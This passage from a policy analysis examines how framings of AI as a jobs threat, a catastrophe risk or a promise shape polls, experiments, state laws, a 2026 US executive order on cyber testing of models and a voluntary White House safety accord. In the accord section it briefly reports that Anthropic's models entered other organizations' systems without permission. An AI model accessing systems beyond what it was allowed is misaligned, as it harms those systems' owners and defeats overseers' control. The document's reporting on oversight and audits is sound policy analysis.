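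*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) found evidence for this explanation. Ladreit had 2,977 Americans read a short article about a food company laying off 20% of its staff. One version gave no reason, and another said machines would replace the workers. Support for retraining, benefits, taxes and regulation was about the same in both groups. People who read about the machines were more likely to think the company was justified, and they worried more about American jobs in general but not about their own.

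Her comparison was a demanding test because everyone had read about layoffs. It shows that blaming machines adds little to the effect of layoffs, but it doesn't measure the effect of layoffs themselves. About three quarters of the people given no reason for the layoffs already supported retraining and financial help, so support had limited room to grow.

An average effect of zero can also hide changes in opinion. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation and jobs, which reduced their concern. It shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand. If half of an audience becomes 6 points more favorable to a policy and the other half 6 points less, the average change is zero.

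Voters' responses also depend on the policy in question. Ladreit cites an experiment in which news about automation increased demand for limits on companies' use of technology but did not change average views on trade or immigration. In another study, workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed their support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

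A personal threat may affect people's views even when a national one does not. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh found that workers' estimates of their own chance of losing a job to automation affect their policy preferences. That is hard to reconcile with Jeffrey's result, unless people respond differently to a risk they already feel than to one a researcher has just told them about. Policy preferences may also change without fear. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had British adults use generative AI. Participants came to like it more and felt no more at risk, yet they supported progressive social policy more strongly.

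### A politician's statement and a petition

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political statements, which are closer to real campaigning than scientific summaries are. In October and November 2024, the researchers gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or none. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to stay at the cutting edge. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

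Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. Its effect on support for particular policies differed much less from that of the other statements. All three, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution.

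The researchers then offered three petitions on the website Change.org that matched the statements. The optimistic and balanced statements each made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition, while the pessimistic one, which warned about jobs, had no significant effect. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore too broad. That the jobs warning did not significantly increase willingness to sign should still concern campaigners who have read Trippenbach's ranking.

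About two months later the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in the policies they wanted, so the effect of one statement from an imaginary politician had worn off. A party that repeats a message for a year might do better, but its opponents would reply. Battiston and his colleagues cite *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (2024), in which Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues found that candidates gain less by promising to protect workers from technology than by promising to protect them from threats such as offshoring.

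### The same fear at 27% and at 73%

Polls from 2026 show that many Americans worry about AI and extinction, but the share depends on the question. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In a September poll for Politico, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). Later that month, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about a threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

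Opinion may have hardened over the summer, but the three questions would probably have produced different answers even on the same day. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can truthfully say that it is unlikely, that the risk is moderate and that they are concerned. The Politico poll also ran just as two Anthropic employees were in the news for estimating a 10% chance within ten years. The Russian state agency Sputnik published a breakdown in Chinese, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). In it, 17% considered the destruction of humanity almost certain and 46% called the risk large or moderate, which adds up to the same 63%. Another 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none.

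Questions about jobs vary in a similar way. Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, asked 6,594 Americans in March 2026 how concerned they were about several possibilities:

| Possibility | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Government has no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI | 79% |
| Young people find fewer job opportunities because of AI | 79% |
| AI eliminates whole industries faster than new ones appear | 77% |
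| AI drives down wages for people like the respondent | 72% |
| The respondent or a relative loses a job to AI within a year | 56% |
| The respondent or a relative loses a job within a year, with no cause given | 52% |

Concern falls as the danger becomes more personal, which fits Ladreit's finding that people fear for the country's jobs more than for their own. In the last two rows, people worry more about losing a job to AI than about losing a job for any reason. Those answers can't both reflect careful belief, because the second event includes the first. Mentioning AI seems to make people slightly more worried, much as mentioning terrorism does in questions about travel insurance.

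Poll results on policy depend even more on which alternatives respondents are offered. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and reported the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). A temporary ban on more powerful systems beat having no rules by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Support for banning a local data center likewise fell from 57% to 38% once the alternative was a data center with safeguards. Supporters of the Sanders bill could accurately cite the 63% result, and its opponents the 66% result. A ban may therefore be popular only until someone proposes a credible alternative. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

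Poll results vary most on competition with China. In the Politico poll, according to Sputnik, 43% would accept falling behind other countries in exchange for safer AI, while 37% preferred to take the risk and keep the lead. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping displaced workers, even if it reduced company profits, and incentives for America to outcompete the world, even if companies profited "while eliminating jobs in the US". People preferred helping workers by 58% to 20%, but few politicians who warn about China would accept the second option as a description of their position.

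Views also differ by party. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to lead in AI. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so for them at least, the China framing was a reason to seek a treaty rather than a race.

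### Worrying about AI and voting on it

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, while about 2% thought extinction likely and did. Leaving AI out can be rational, since a voter may think that politicians can't do anything about the danger, or that it is decades away and other problems are more immediate. Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues early in 2026, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. Both surveys came before the summer's break-in and the public warnings of September, so AI's rank may well have risen since.

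In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but only about 3% of all participants did. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, so some people may have forgotten. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

A small group can still matter in a close election. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House district and 6% of them, or 18,000, give AI priority. If three quarters of those would have supported the same party anyway, the other 4,500 are more than enough to decide some races. But those voters need to know which candidate to choose. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, in which Americans had little confidence in either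 party to manage AI. Voters who saw both parties make similar attacks on data centers had little reason to feel otherwise.

Ballot measures avoid this difficulty because people can vote against a data center without changing party or deciding how important AI is compared with health care. Giella reports that Sanders told the Senate the November results on such measures were "an unmistakable message". The results clearly showed opposition to data centers, but people opposed them for many different reasons.

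## From speeches to laws and executive decisions

Voters make policy directly when they reject a local data center, but legislators and officials make nearly all other decisions about AI. A framing can affect those decisions only by influencing these policymakers. It might send the subject to a friendlier committee or agency, change which experts they listen to, make one legal instrument seem more suitable than another, or bring new groups into a coalition.

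In their study of early state laws, Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching a new issue to whichever policy area where it will meet the least political resistance. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican legislator named Chaney sponsored a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied it. Chaney then stressed transparency instead, saying that "we need to see inside the black box". Legislators removed the requirement that the software be free of bias, kept public access to its data, and passed the bill unanimously.

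When the framing changed to a complaint about secrecy, the law changed too, because disclosure was enough to address that complaint. But the framing may not have been the only cause. Some legislators doubted that anyone could certify software as unbiased. The American Bail Coalition, whose industry stood to lose if software replaced cash bail, also campaigned for transparency.

In Illinois, Republican support for regulating AI in hiring varied with what employers would have to do. In 2019, legislators from both parties supported a bill requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring employers to report applicants' race. In the survey by Jacobson and her colleagues, 67% of Democratic state legislators preferred formal regulation of AI, compared with 38% of Republicans.

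Support from academics may have helped a Colorado AI bill win Republican votes. No academics testified on a 2021 bill about AI in insurance pricing, which passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill on facial recognition had the support of six academics and won more Republican votes. But the bills also involved different industries, so the academics may not explain the extra votes. Any influence they had may also be temporary. Dye argues in a draft on congressional hearings that academics testify most when an issue is new, before interest groups have produced their own analyses.

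### Stories and fact sheets for state legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the best experiment on how policymakers respond to AI framings. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. The emails also stressed either economic and international competition or AI's ethical and social effects.

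In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar. They found that stories raised engagement by 34% over the control message and expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, about 134 would have engaged after a story and 128 after expert information. The researchers concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, but not better.

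The ethical and economic framings worked equally well within each party. A campaigner could reasonably expect a legislator to open an email about a wrongful arrest as readily as one about China. Offices in states without AI laws engaged more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

But opening an email shows much less commitment than voting for a bill. A staff member may have clicked out of curiosity, and a legislator may attend a webinar to prepare arguments against its hosts. AI was also an unfamiliar subject for most states in 2021. An experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring real decisions. He told the Niskanen Center that he prepared briefings on 16 bills that a Southern state legislature was considering, met about 75 legislators, and measured whether the information changed their positions. A similar experiment on AI could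 give every legislator the same facts about a bill, vary only the framing, and compare cosponsorship and votes.

### Whether Congress follows the public

Schiff looked for public influence on Congress in 4.9 million Twitter messages that used the hashtag #AI between 2017 and 2019. In a week when the number of public messages was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more AI messages than their usual 6.7, a rise of 22%. The same rise in congressional messages predicted only 2% more messages from the public. This suggests that Congress was following the public more than leading it, though a news event could have prompted both to post.

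The link was statistically significant for messages about innovation (20%) but not for those about ethics (13%) or competition with China (4%). The estimate for ethics was too imprecise to rule out a real effect, so it doesn't show that Congress ignored the public on ethics. People who used #AI in those years were also probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most voters.

The share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned ethics nevertheless rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Something other than the public on Twitter must have caused most of the increase in Congress. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups are plausible causes, and members may also copy one another. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research at New York University, reports that state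 legislators respond to national politicians as well as to their own constituents.

### Testing by an administration that opposes regulation

In March 2026 the White House (2026) sent Congress a list of recommendations built on the promise framing. It opposed any new federal body to write AI rules and wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. But it wanted national security agencies to be able to understand what the most advanced models could do.

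That modest request soon became more urgent. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms. The administration drafted an order on testing, but Trump canceled the signing on May 21, saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

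Trump signed a version of the order on June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes it as nearly identical to a draft leaked in May. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identifies two notable differences. The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while the final order allowed 30 and gave the commerce secretary a consulting role. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. Trump's worry about China may therefore have shortened the review by two thirds, but the order kept the testing.

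The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by crediting American success to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then sets up the following process:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
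3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose which partners, such as operators of vital services, get early access to strengthen their defenses.

Developers can refuse to take part, and the order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement. The test for whether a model is covered is based only on cyber abilities, so a model would not be covered just because it could help design a biological virus or resisted human control.

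Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He was referring to Biden's rules, many of which Trump had repealed within hours of taking office. Both presidents came to want the government to know more about powerful models, but Biden had required developers to report, while Trump asked them to volunteer.

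Ten days after Trump signed the order, it became harder to call the system voluntary. The Commerce Department used export controls (legal limits on sending sensitive technology abroad) to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a *De Facto AI Model Licensing System* in the title of an October 2026 article. A company has a strong reason to volunteer for a test if it knows officials can take its best product off the market.

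The withdrawal may have been a response to a real security danger, but Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. On the day Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic, although the government later used a different power. Hostility to Anthropic would be a more likely motive if officials had let a rival keep selling a model with the same test results.

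Outsiders can't make that comparison because the results are classified and the government has kept the testing framework secret. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups asked Trump in a letter to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). The groups ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They could disagree about what the rules should be and still agree that the public should see them. They also presented openness as a way to keep America's lead over China, adopting Trump's own framing. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

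### The White House Accord and its auditors

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On September 29, Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk. It describes four layers of protection:

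- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. This commitment concerns losing control of AI, although Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax two weeks earlier. He did not change his wider message. On the same day, he backed a rapid expansion of data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*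 that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

A presidential task force took up the work in October. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had 120 days to advise on how government should handle AI. It commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, so security officials are again in charge of the subject.

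*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the task force and the companies set on December 3. By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Nobody has set a date for finishing an audit, and an auditor hired on December 31 could wait a month for standards to audit against.

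In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the White House describes fairly specific controls meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The Accord could still fail if the standards are weak, which is a risk because each company writes its own standards and pays its own auditor. Public audit reports would make it much easier to tell a serious inspection from a superficial one.

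### Why Trump adopted controls

Several explanations fit the American decisions, and more than one may be right.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of catastrophe persuaded Trump | The Accord covers models that break into other systems | He was still dismissing such warnings in September |
| Events forced him to act | Mythos came before the June order, and the break-ins came before the Accord | Events don't explain why he chose voluntary measures |
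| Security agencies wanted access | The NSA director decides which models count as covered | Their advice to the president is secret |
| Companies lobbied for mild rules | The review shrank from 90 days to 30, and leading companies praised the order | Anthropic had to withdraw two models |
| Trump wanted to reassure voters | He signed the Accord five weeks before the midterms | Officials set deadlines a month after the midterms |

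Events best explain the timing of the controls. The promise framing is more useful for explaining why they are brief, voluntary and mostly about security. But companies that wanted little regulation used the same language about innovation and China, so the framing may have been a respectable way to give them what they wanted. Successive drafts of the order, with the agencies' and companies' comments, would help show whether Trump's beliefs or the companies' lobbying mattered more. If the limit fell to 30 days after Trump objected but before companies complained, his beliefs probably mattered more.

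### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain kept Sunak's AI Safety Institute but changed its stated reason for having it. On February 14, 2025, the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The title of the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), combined the catastrophe and promise framings.

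The institute would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech, and would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI. "Security" suggests an enemy, whereas "safety" also covers accidents and discrimination. The new name therefore made police and intelligence agencies more obvious partners and made discrimination experts seem less relevant.

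Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and some later evidence supports him. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million program of research on keeping AI systems under human control, a subject it might have neglected under the new "security" framing. To find out how much the framing mattered, a researcher could compare the institute's budget, job advertisements and publications from the years before and after the change. If the institute had never done much work on bias, dropping that work changed little except its image.

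Kyle's announcement came three days after Vance's speech in Paris, where Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit statement. The British government had good reasons to please Washington, including trade and American investment. It also wanted AI to help the economy grow, and had published a plan for that in January 2025. In June, the Trump administration also removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

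Labour's 2024 election victory is a weaker explanation. The party had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, a tougher policy than Sunak's. It kept the old name for seven months after taking office, and by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill containing those rules. Cabinet papers could show whether Kyle had planned the name change before Trump won the American election that November. If he had, pressure from the new administration would be a much less convincing explanation.

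### Catastrophe warnings become disclosure laws

California state senator Scott Wiener framed two AI bills in much the same way, but only the second became law. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophes, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2025 he signed the second, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

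Under California's SB 53, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. They have 15 days to report most incidents, but 24 hours if there is an immediate danger to life. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators but don't have to hire any, so Trump's voluntary accord is more demanding than SB 53 on this point.

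The framing stayed the same, so it can't explain why Newsom rejected SB 1047 but signed SB 53. He had objected in 2024 that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost, but SB 53 also applies to models above a computing threshold. A better explanation is that SB 53 was milder. Between the two bills, Newsom asked academic experts for advice, and they recommended transparency. Industry opposition also weakened. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

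New York's RAISE Act became milder after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act in December, and the final version dropped that prohibition and followed California's approach. Developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027.

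Warnings of catastrophe probably helped put both laws on the agenda, since the laws define their subject as catastrophe, but lobbying probably had more influence on what they require. Researchers could test this by comparing each draft with the letters that companies and safety groups sent. Lobbying would be a convincing explanation if the governors' changes repeat companies' wording, but expert advice would be a better one if the changes follow the academics' report.

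### Campaign money and state laws

In August 2025, investors and executives, including the firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. The group favors a single national standard for AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

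Comparing donations with votes would show little by itself, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. A better test would be to follow legislators whose views were on record before the money arrived and see which of them changed position. This would still miss some of the effect, because the attacks on Bores could lead a legislator to drop a bill even if the group spent nothing in that legislator's district.

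The fight over state AI laws is one sign that voters do not determine federal AI policy. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) reports that three surveys in 2025 found strong opposition in both parties to overriding these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have done so from a budget bill. Trump still revived the idea in his order of December 2025, and the White House included it in its recommendations of March 2026. A leader who was simply following the polls would have dropped it. Industry pressure and a sincere belief that 50 sets of rules will slow American companies down are both better explanations for its return.

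The bipartisan version is a House discussion draft of June 2026 by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would pair federal control of rules on AI development with audits of developers by licensed outside organizations. It uses the same figures as California for a catastrophe, 50 people or $1 billion. A developer's precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This rule combines the promise and catastrophe framings in one calculation, and its strictness would depend heavily on how auditors valued potential benefits such as undiscovered cures.

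### Many speeches about jobs and little compensation

Leaders talk about job losses far more readily than they fund help for displaced workers. In the draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the part on workers covers education, scholarships, employment forecasts, better data and disclosures about layoffs. Its only provision on financial help for displaced workers is a study of a possible program. The White House recommendations likewise offer training and research on how AI changes work. Chueri and Törnberg found that compensation is scarce in speeches too.

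Cost is part of the reason. Paying $500 a week for six months to 100,000 displaced workers would cost $1.3 billion, and the government would have to decide who had lost a job to AI. Requiring employers to fill in another line on a form costs far less. Like SB 53, the jobs laws that states have passed, including Connecticut's and California's on layoff notices, rely on this kind of low-cost requirement. Jacobson and her colleagues found that mild measures such as notices are often the most that both parties will accept, whatever problem the sponsor describes.

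Legislators also have less reason to hurry because the clearest job losses so far come from reduced hiring of young people rather than layoffs. Congress can move quickly when unemployment is obvious. In March 2020, within weeks of the first pandemic closures, it added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. If AI caused sudden mass layoffs and Congress responded the same way, the lack of a visible crisis would explain its earlier inaction better than weak speeches about jobs would. If Congress still offered only training, beliefs about work and welfare would be a more likely explanation.

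Trump, by contrast, adopted controls while rejecting warnings of catastrophe. These positions can largely coexist, because a president can worry that hackers could use AI to empty bank accounts without believing that AI could cause human extinction. The NSA can also test for hacking skills without settling what superintelligence might do. But controls aimed only at hacking may leave gaps, because a leader who thinks losing control of AI is a fantasy has little reason to fund research on it or to examine models that companies use only inside their own laboratories.

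### The agenda of the new Congress

The Congress elected in November 2026 meets on January 3, 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Every unfinished bill expires when the old Congress ends, so sponsors have to reintroduce them. Sanders has said he will do so with his superintelligence ban, but most of the new agenda will depend on committee leaders.

Party control can change which framing of AI gets committee hearings, even if no member changes their mind. By custom, Sanders would become chair of the Senate HELP committee and could call as many hearings on AI and jobs as he liked. Ron Wyden, who wants longer unemployment benefits, is in line to chair the finance committee, which handles unemployment insurance. Ted Cruz will lose the chair of the commerce committee, where his talks with Amy Klobuchar on biological and nuclear dangers stalled in September.

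Passing laws will be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Amram's list of members who take catastrophic risk seriously has 42 senators and 120 representatives, which would be well short even if they all supported the same bill, and that is unlikely. A compromise that Trump can accept therefore has better prospects than a ban. The Accord leaves some room for such a compromise, because its signatories acknowledged that turning their commitments into law might eventually make sense.

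Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Committees could demand the secret testing framework, ask why the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its models, and call the Accord's auditors to testify. The companies' standards are due on January 31, and the task force's 120 days end in mid-February, so the new chairs will have something to examine almost immediately.
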